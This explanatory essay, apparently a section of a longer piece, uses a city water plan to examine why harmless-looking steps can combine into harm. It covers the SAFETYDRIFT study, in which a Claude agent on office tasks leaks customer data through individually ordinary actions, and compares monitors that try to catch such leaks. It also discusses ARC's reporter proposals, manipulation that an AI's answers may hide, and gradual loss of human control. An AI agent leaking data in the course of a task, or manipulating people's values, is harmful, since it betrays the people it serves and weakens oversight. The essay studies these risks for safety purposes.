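For the water plan, u₁ is water without the anti-corrosion chemical, u₂ is water without high chlorine, and f is lead in the taps.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and points out that the basic fact is old. Security researchers, for instance, have studied for decades how someone can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera applies this fact to AI systems that engineers assemble from separately tested parts, and argues that no improvement in the parts can guarantee that the whole system is safe.

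One counterexample refutes the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often safe parts make an unsafe one. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several software tools, and found that 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency, where an action needs several earlier results at once. In the paper's running example, a travel assistant can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. Nearly all such dependencies are presumably harmless. Steps often combine to produce something new, but the figure doesn't measure how often the result is harmful.

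### Counting the combinations

The council could ask about steps two at a time. With 200 steps, there are 200 × 199 ÷ 2, or 19,900, pairs. At one question a minute, day and night, that would take two weeks. Larger combinations soon become impossible to check:

| Steps in the combination | Number of combinations | Time at one question a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,900 | 14 days |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 2.5 years |
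| 4 | 64,684,950 | 123 years |
| 6 | About 82 billion | About 157,000 years |

How far the council would need to go depends on how many steps a typical harm needs. The best figures come from software, where combinations of conditions often cause faults without anybody attacking the system. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to be present together to trigger each failure they studied in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database.

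Depending on the software system, a single condition was enough to cause 29% to 68% of failures. One or two conditions accounted for 70% to 97%, and no failure needed more than six. If plans behaved like software, checking each step alone would miss 32% to 71% of the faults, while also checking every pair would find most of them. Plans for a city may not behave like software, though, and nobody has collected similar figures for long plans.

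### Finding a harmful pair

Suppose exactly one pair of steps makes the water unsafe. The reporter will say "no" about each of the 200 steps, whichever pair it is, so the answers don't show that a harmful pair exists. Asking whether any of the 200 steps makes the water unsafe on its own would save time, but the answer would still be "no". A single question about whether the whole plan makes the water unsafe would get a "yes".

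To repair the plan, the council needs to know which pair of steps is responsible. There are 19,900 possible pairs, and 14 yes/no answers can distinguish only 16,384, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 15 questions. A simple method needs at most 16. The council first asks whether the water would be unsafe if the city carried out only the first 100 steps, then keeps halving the range according to the answers. After eight questions, it knows that the first 41 steps make the water unsafe and the first 40 do not, so step 41 must belong to the pair. The council then asks about step 41 together with the first 20 steps, then the first 30, and so on, and identifies step 36 after five more questions.

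Mathematicians call this problem learning a *hidden graph*, and it attracted interest because it arises in genome sequencing. The steps are points, and a line joins any two that are harmful together. The questioner may ask whether a chosen set of points contains a line. In *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log n) Queries per Edge* (2008), Angluin and Chen gave a method for finding all m lines among n points with a number of questions proportional to m × log n. Unless a large share of all pairs are harmful, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The counting argument gives a minimum of 122 questions for finding ten harmful pairs among 200 steps, while asking about each pair would take 19,900.

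Larger combinations can be much harder to find. Suppose the council knows of ten harmful pairs that have no steps in common, and suspects that some combination of ten steps, one from each pair, is also harmful. A question that includes both steps of a known pair will get a "yes" whether or not the suspected combination exists, so a useful question can include only one step from each pair. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose one step from each pair, and each needs its own question. Angluin and Chen proved that the number of questions can grow very quickly when harmful combinations differ in size.

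The council doesn't need a complete map, because it can find one harmful pair, drop or change one of the two steps, and ask the whole-plan question again about the new plan. Each round takes at most 17 questions. In the example with ten pairs, the council would be left with one step from each, and it could check with a single question whether those ten steps were harmful together.

The council might also ask of each step whether leaving it out would prevent the harm. This works if the plan contains one harmful pair of steps, but not if it contains two separate pairs, because leaving out a step from one pair still allows the other pair to cause the harm. Parfit discusses a similar case in which two men shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man could have saved the victim by not firing.

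| What the council asks | 200 steps that each add 0.9 units | One harmful pair | Two separate harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this step do the harm alone? | "No" for every step | "No" for every step | "No" for every step |
| How much of the harm does this step do alone? | 0.9 units each, so the council can work out the total | None, for every step | None, for every step |
| Would leaving out this step prevent the harm? | "No" for every step | "Yes" for two steps | "No" for every step |
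| Will the whole plan do the harm? | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Questions about part of a plan are harder for the AI to answer than questions about all of it. To say what would happen if the city carried out only the first 41 steps, the AI has to forecast a future that nobody is proposing. Some of these futures make little sense, such as one in which the city opens a pumping station it never built.

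### Steps that cancel harm

The search also relies on the assumption that adding a step never makes a harmful set of steps harmless. Real plans often break this assumption. It holds for Spera's capabilities because a system never loses a capability once it has it, and Spera uses this to prove that every part of a safe set is safe. In a city, however, one step can undo the harm of another. In 2004, Washington's water supplier began adding orthophosphate, an anti-corrosion chemical, to reduce the lead that the change of disinfectant had released.

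Suppose step 42 of the council's plan adds orthophosphate in the same week that step 41 changes the disinfectant. The true answer to the whole-plan question is now "no", because the residents are safe if the city carries out every step on time. But that "no" doesn't apply if the city runs short of money and skips step 42. Halving the list also stops working. The first 41 steps are harmful even though the first 100 are harmless, so a "no" about a longer list no longer rules out harm from the shorter lists inside it.

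In the worst case, just one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of steps is harmful, and every larger set contains something that cancels the harm. Each question then tests a single set, and no order of questions helps. Real plans are unlikely to be this extreme, but even one cancelling step can make a fix harmful. If the council drops step 42 because of an unrelated problem, it brings the lead back. It therefore has to ask about the whole plan again after every change, however small.

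The council can also ask about incomplete versions of the plan. "Is there any step that would make the water unsafe if the city left it out?" covers 200 cases at once. "Is there any point at which stopping the plan would leave the water unsafe?" covers interruptions such as a cancelled budget or a new mayor. If the answer to either is yes, the council doesn't have to reject the plan. It could instead require the city to take steps 41 and 42 together or not at all.

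### AI agents on ordinary office tasks

For AI systems, the clearest evidence of harm from harmless-looking steps comes from *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent looks up customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs and sends the summary. Each action has an ordinary reason and nobody has attacked the system, but the message also includes the raw customer data.

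They ran the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated office, 5 to 10 times each. This produced 357 records totaling 2,947 steps. After every step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. A record counted as a violation if the agent had seen sensitive data and had also used the network in a way it could not undo.

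| Kind of task | Records | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Fixing software | 67 | 2 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori then compared ways of detecting violations in 72 records they had set aside, 38 with violations and 34 without. A language model that judged each action separately caught 20 of the 38 violations and falsely flagged 13 of the 34 clean records. When it was shown the last three actions, it caught 22 but falsely flagged 16. A monitor that tracked what the agent had done since the beginning, and used the other records to estimate the danger for each kind of task, caught 36 and falsely flagged 4. On average, it warned 3.7 steps before the violation.

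These numbers probably overstate both the danger and the monitor's success. The labels depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed the personal details before sending an email could still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks, which makes 100 out of 100 hard to interpret. The monitor also tracks the same features that determine the labels, an advantage the language model didn't have. The paper's claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety follows from how it defines the agent's state, in which exposure to data can rise but never fall.

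The comparison still supports the main point about step questions, since whether sending an email is safe depends on what the agent has read. Order also matters, because an agent that sends the email before reading the customer records leaks nothing. A list of harmful pairs would therefore have to specify which step comes first, and the council should ask about the steps in the order the city will take them.

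### Harm that begins outside the plan

A plan can also combine with other people's actions. If other towns already put 95 units of the pollutant into the river, a plan that adds 10 will take the total over the limit of 100. American courts and agencies have dealt with this problem since the 1970s under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

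In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider pending proposals together if they will have a "cumulative or synergistic environmental impact" on a region. The phrase covers both effects that add up and effects that interact. Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations requiring agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. The council recognised in the regulations that serious damage can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

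Those regulations are no longer in force. The White House office dropped its definition of cumulative effects in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In February 2025 it withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective that April, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Act requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects and doesn't use the word "cumulative". Under guidance from February 2025, agencies should study foreseeable effects whether or not they could be called cumulative. Each agency now relies on its own procedures.

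The Supreme Court also gave American agencies more discretion over how far beyond a project their reviews should look, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The Court held that the board did not have to study the effects of additional drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because those would be separate projects. It did not overrule the 1976 decision, and agencies still have to study the foreseeable effects of the project under review.

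The council makes the same choice when it words a question. The question "Will this plan add more than 100 units to the river?" leaves out everyone else's pollution, while "Will the river contain more than 100 units if we carry out this plan?" includes it. The answer to the second question can be "yes" even if the plan adds nothing, so the council would also need to ask what the river will contain without the plan.

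### What whole-plan questions leave to the wording

One question about the whole plan can cover any number of small additions and any combination of steps. The council doesn't have to guess which steps might interact, as long as the AI's model includes the interaction. This is a large advantage over going through the list, and it takes one answer instead of 200.

The question still covers only the harm it names. The council could learn that the water will be safe in every home without learning that two steps of the plan will together drive a family off its farm. If the council instead asks whether the whole plan will harm anyone, the answer again depends on the baseline, because the family loses from the plan as a whole but gains from the sale once the new prices are in force.

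Even a question about the whole plan can fail to reveal harm that adds up across people. Suppose the plan raises the risk of a fatal illness by 1 in 100,000 for each of 500,000 residents, causing about five extra deaths. If the council asks, "Will the whole plan raise anyone's risk of death by more than 1 in 10,000?", the true answer is "no". The question covers all 200 steps but applies its limit to each resident separately, so the answer doesn't reveal the total harm, just as the answer about 1 unit of pollutant didn't. The council could ask how many deaths to expect in the whole city, but it would then have to decide how many it would accept.

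## Whether clear questions about the near future are enough

The council could ask only whether everyone in the city will be alive, fed and unhurt tomorrow, and postpone the harder questions about harm, consent and the combined effect of 200 steps. Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to a similar approach, narrow elicitation, which covers only clear questions. They did so mainly because it was a sensible place to start, but they also saw "a good chance" that it would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

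Their argument treats people rather like the diamond in the SmartVault. The vault's AI can protect the diamond without knowing what the owner wants it for. Similarly, an AI could keep people safe while they "grow up and become wiser" and work out for themselves what they want. This argument depends on four premises:

1. When things are going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and safe, so an unclear answer is itself a warning.
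2. People can therefore reject any plan that gets an unclear answer.
3. They need to judge only the next day or so, because they can leave later decisions to their later selves or to others they trust.
4. Subtle manipulation is rare unless somebody chooses their actions to bring it about, so people can guard against it by comparing many futures that look equally good.

### When an unclear answer is a warning

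"Alive" and "healthy" are vague words, but most people are not close to being borderline cases. Whether the residents are alive also remains a clear question when the technology around them becomes too strange to follow. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's notice, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the reporter should give the right answer even if a robber takes the diamond by means nobody could understand. Mark Xu added that the world might become strange faster than people could learn to understand it. He hoped that clear questions would push AI systems to give people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

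The history of medicine partly supports the first premise. Mechanical ventilators can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, and doctors and lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a patient is alive. The unclear answer is a good warning that something has gone wrong for that patient, but it would have been a bad reason to reject ventilators, which save many people who recover completely.

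Clear answers can also be too reassuring. The farming family is alive, healthy and safe before and after selling its land, so a council that asked only about these basics would find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume that people will accept a future in which AI systems look after the basics and mostly wait for people to decide what else is good. On that approach, the city should not settle the dispute over the farm before it has to. It might lease the land for ten years instead of buying it, though the family would still face the new water prices.

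### Asking why things look normal

The council can reject unclear plans only if it knows which ones are unclear, but narrow elicitation doesn't stop the reporter from answering "yes" in a borderline case.

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking *why* things look as they do. Suppose a camera shows people living ordinary lives. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as usual, and the camera recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, actors trained to look happy, or people whose neurons are partly controlled by tiny computers. In each case, somebody has to work to make the scene look normal, since a moving picture, for example, could show almost anything.

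The reporter must distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but when the ordinary explanation is false, it doesn't have to describe what really happened. If kidnappers have replaced a man with a double, the reporter is allowed to answer that the two look alike by chance, but not that the man looks the same as yesterday because he is the same man.

Christiano and colleagues apply this to several borderline cases. In one, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, so they don't require any particular answer. They even allow the reporter to answer that the atoms came together by chance, but not that somebody picked the strawberry from an ordinary plant. If the AI made the plant too, we can ask where the plant came from, and keep going back until we reach one that was growing before the AI did anything unusual, which was clearly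 a strawberry plant.

Another case is a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. It should still say that an untouched chair is the one you sat on a minute ago, because that is why the chair looks the same. Now suppose someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. We may not know whether it is still the same chair, and the reporter doesn't have to decide. But it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, when it looks the same because someone carefully chose matching pieces.

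Questions can also rest on a false theory. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI has learned that viruses do. The reporter doesn't have to explain viruses, and Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, because the idea is too poorly developed to give clear answers. Ideally, though, if ten guests caught flu at a party, the reporter would say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is these people's word for the real cause of such outbreaks. If the guests had been poisoned instead, it would not say that miasma had made them ill.

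In the last case, Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his neurons tipped the choice. The reporter is allowed to call this chance, because people expect no further explanation of a random choice and don't understand the chemistry of neurons anyway. Alice also asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris", but only because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it. The reporter is not allowed to say that he answered from what he learned in school, because people do expect an explanation for why someone knows a capital city, and this one is false.

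The council can use the same method to check the water. The answer to "Are the lead results low because there is little lead in the water?" is "no" if the city has moved all its sampling to homes without lead pipes. The method is weaker when people expect no explanation. If machines can sway Bob's random choices without the reporter having to mention it, they might also influence which street he walks down and whom he meets there.

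### The cost of rejecting unclear plans

Suppose a plan includes a dementia treatment that replaces dead brain cells with tiny devices, and patients recognise their families again. If the council asks whether a treated patient remembers her wedding in the ordinary way, the answer is unclear, or even "no", as it was for Bob and the capital of France. Rejecting every plan that doesn't get a clear "yes" to this question would protect people from having their minds taken over, but it would also leave these patients ill.

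Whether it is worth rejecting all unclear plans depends on how often they would turn out badly. If a disaster costs $400 million and a good plan is worth $20 million, the council gains by rejecting them all as long as more than one in 21 would be a disaster. If a disaster could kill everyone, even a tiny chance of it would justify rejection. An unclear plan is also more likely to be a disaster if an AI has searched for plans that pass the council's questions.

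Instead of rejecting a plan for good, the council can also postpone it until people understand the devices better, although some patients would die in the meantime. This fits Christiano and colleagues' aim of keeping options open until people are wiser.

Waiting is safe only if cautious people don't fall too far behind others who accept the same plans immediately. Christiano and colleagues say a main priority is to keep people who take the conservative approach competitive. They assume that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it gathers resources for them. If that assumption is wrong, the people who reject unclear plans may have little say over what happens.

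### Leaving the future to later selves

Someone still has to answer the hard questions eventually. For example, people may one day need to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, and they may not yet have the concepts to do so. Christiano and colleagues propose a form of *indirect normativity*, in which an AI is given a process for working out what is good instead of a finished description of it.

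Suppose the AI could lock your door tonight or leave it unlocked. It predicts what you will be like tomorrow in each case, and you ask the reporter clear questions about both versions of yourself. If one of them has missed a meal, you will probably prefer the other. You only decide which version you would rather trust with the next decision, without trying to work out the long-term consequences of locking the door. That person then chooses whom to trust the day after, and so on. You can also choose somebody else, perhaps because you are about to die or think they will make wiser decisions.

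The AI can act before any of this happens. It predicts the whole chain, estimates how much the last person in it would like the result of each action available today, and picks an action based on those estimates. It doesn't need to predict that person's opinions in detail, because it can assume that they will want to be safe and to have the means to act on their decisions, whatever they come to value.

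Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough sketch and mention several complications. The future is uncertain, so people would be choosing among probabilities of different later selves. People in the chain may also wish the AI had done something different earlier. In the water plan, a council that found lead in the taps in year four would wish the city had kept its anti-corrosion chemical in year two. Ideally, the AI would predict this regret and change the plan before the first vote. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to use such regrets, but acknowledge that this makes the method considerably more complicated.

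### How a chain of good days can go wrong

A chain of daily handovers has many chances to fail. If each handover carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one serious mistake in 30 years is about 67%. Yearly handovers would give far fewer chances to fail, but a year is much harder to judge than a day.

A mistake matters more if it changes what the councillors value. A later council that regrets buying a farm may be able to sell it back, but councillors whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values and may see nothing to regret. The chain can therefore drift a long way even though each person in it is content with the next.

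Christiano and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" whether repeated delegation leads to good outcomes, but they reply that people already depend on it. Our choices today affect who we will be tomorrow, and we trust that person to choose sensibly in turn. Future people will also have more time and better tools than we do. If they still can't work out what to do, Christiano and colleagues see no real hope that anyone else could.

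In 2022, one of the report's authors explained the idea with dates. Someone today may be unable to tell whether life in 2030 is going well, but they can first rely on a person in 2028 to check that 2029 is going well, and then leave the judgment about 2030 to a person in 2029. The author found this process a little frightening, but no worse than the way each of us already plans the coming year.

This comparison leaves out the AI's search. In ordinary life, nobody searches through thousands of possible versions of you for the one you would most like to trust. Picking the candidate who looks most trustworthy from so many favours any who look trustworthy but aren't. Christiano and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that delegating to a range of possible people may sometimes be better than delegating to a single favourite.

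### Manipulation that nobody would notice

If you look at a prediction of yourself in 24 hours, you can check that you have eaten and that nobody has shot you. But you may not be able to tell that a clever acquaintance has talked you into something you would once have rejected, or that a virus has begun to change your values. Christiano and colleagues say that narrow answers won't reveal this. When something happens for reasons people can't follow, the reporter may call it chance, even if someone planned it. Christiano and colleagues considered aiming for a reporter that could recognise manipulation, but doubted that their methods could produce one.

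One approach relies on manipulation being rare. Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to you. But you could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand you had no reason to prefer one over another. In nearly all of those other futures, you think devoting your life to paperclips is a bad idea. The AI can compare these futures and discover that your new goal is unusual, without knowing how the advertisement worked.

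We can test this with made-up numbers. In each row of the table, the AI compares 1,000 futures that look equally good to you today.

| What differs between the futures | What your later selves conclude | What the majority view suggests | Is it a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement you see | One wants to make paperclips and 999 don't | Don't make paperclips | Yes |
| The mixture of gases you breathe | 990 slowly lose their reason and ten stay sane | Trust the 990 | No |
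| The book you read | One finds a sound argument for a surprising view and 999 never see it | Ignore the argument | No |

Christiano and colleagues raise a version of the second case themselves. They answer that the AI should normally favour the average result but give more weight to futures that closely resemble the conditions people are adapted to, which would favour ordinary air.

It doesn't help with the book, because reading is an ordinary way to change one's mind. The AI could predict whether your other later selves would also accept the argument if they read it, but their agreement wouldn't prove it sound, because a misleading argument might persuade most of them too.

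The AI also has to consider what the marketer might have done differently. If it compares only its own possible actions, the same advertisement could appear in every future, and your love of paperclips would look normal. The AI may know that someone is trying to influence you but not how. Christiano and colleagues hope it could still estimate what you would have thought without that influence, though they call this "plausible but far from certain".

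The AI may find it easier to make people like a bad result than to produce a good one. The proposed protection is *decoupled feedback*, in which the people who judge a future are not the people living in it. If the water plan included the publicity campaign for meters, the AI would predict how residents who had never seen the campaign would judge the resulting future. Making people happy with their own future would then not improve the AI's score.

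The judges still have to understand a future very different from the present. If it is too strange for them, they may just ask whether the people there are happy, and the publicity would again improve the score. The author who gave the example about 2030 expected the judgments to be much easier, close to the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow. The same author suggested that people could decide which influences they *want* instead of trying to detect every bad one. But we form many of our views by talking to people who are competing for influence, perhaps with help from AI advisers, so it could be hard to say which influences to allow.

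### Losing influence without a manipulator

Comparing futures works only if most of them are free of the problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that might occur in nearly all of them. They argue that even gradual progress in AI could erode people's influence over the systems that society depends on, such as the economy, culture and government, to the point of existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives could cause this without a hostile AI or any single advance that transforms the world.

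Part of the reason is that these systems have always needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has an incentive to keep them reasonably content, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over the work.

In the council's city, this might begin when the water engineers start accepting nearly all of the AI's recommendations because they are usually right. The council then employs fewer engineers, and after some years nobody is left who could challenge a recommendation. Meanwhile, more of the city's income comes from automated businesses and less from residents' wages, so the council can ignore residents' complaints without losing much money. Each decision saves money or improves the service, and the decisions aren't part of anyone's plan to remove people from power.

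Suppose the share of the city's important decisions that people really make falls each day by 0.05% of what it was the day before. After 10 years, the share is 16% of its starting value, and after 20 years it is less than 3%. On each of the 7,300 days, the reporter can truthfully say that everyone will be alive, healthy and safe tomorrow. Comparing a thousand possible tomorrows wouldn't help, because much the same thing is happening in all of them.

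*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a gradual loss of control with no single defining event and no single AI causing it. In its example, AI replaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. A question about food would then get a clear "no", but possibly too late for people to do much about it.

Christiano and colleagues' method partly addresses this. They expect a reasonably competent AI to understand that future people will be unhappy if they end up without power. If the AI predicts the whole chain of delegates, it could foresee an objection from someone in year 20 who has no say in how the city is run, and take that objection into account today. This works only if that person still minds having no say. It also works better for a single AI's plan than for changes spread across thousands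 of organisations. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which no city or individual can provide alone.

The main objection to such scenarios is that the process might not run so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account among others, identifies a common assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption needs a good explanation, because people who are losing their jobs can strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology, and businesses may struggle to pay for better AI if their customers have no income. If people react early enough, their share of decisions might never fall to 3%.

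This makes a complete loss of influence less likely, but questions about tomorrow would still be no better at detecting a partial loss. To react, people would have to notice the change in another way, perhaps by comparing their position with their position ten years earlier. The council can ask for that comparison in advance: "In year ten, could the city replace the AI with human operators within a month?" This question is about as clear as one about whether people will have enough to eat, so narrow elicitation could cover it if it weren't limited to judging the next day or so. But the council would have to think of asking about year ten, and would need similar questions about every other kind of influence it wanted residents to keep.

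### What the Alignment Research Center has said since

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to return to indirect normativity "in much more detail in future articles". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked mainly on understanding what AI models are doing. In November 2022, ARC proposed finding the normal reason why a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. If this worked, it could separate ordinary explanations from all others, as the border cases require. ARC's follow-up *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* still described the goal as AI that would "protect humans and maximize option value".

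In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking only for themselves, returns to the question and finds a local version of indirect normativity the most plausible. In this version, an AI helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. This would need decoupled feedback, so that the AI improved the world instead of the user's opinion of it. But the researcher says the centre has spent very little time on this recently, calls it the most neglected part of the agenda, and doesn't expect to be able to test such techniques for years.

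Christiano also returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a roughly 10% chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain how trained models work and use the explanations to predict how the models will behave. He still believes such explanations could help engineers reward good-looking results according to what caused them, but says the centre hasn't spent much time on this lately. The announcement doesn't discuss whether narrow answers would be enough. The centre's home page still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda.
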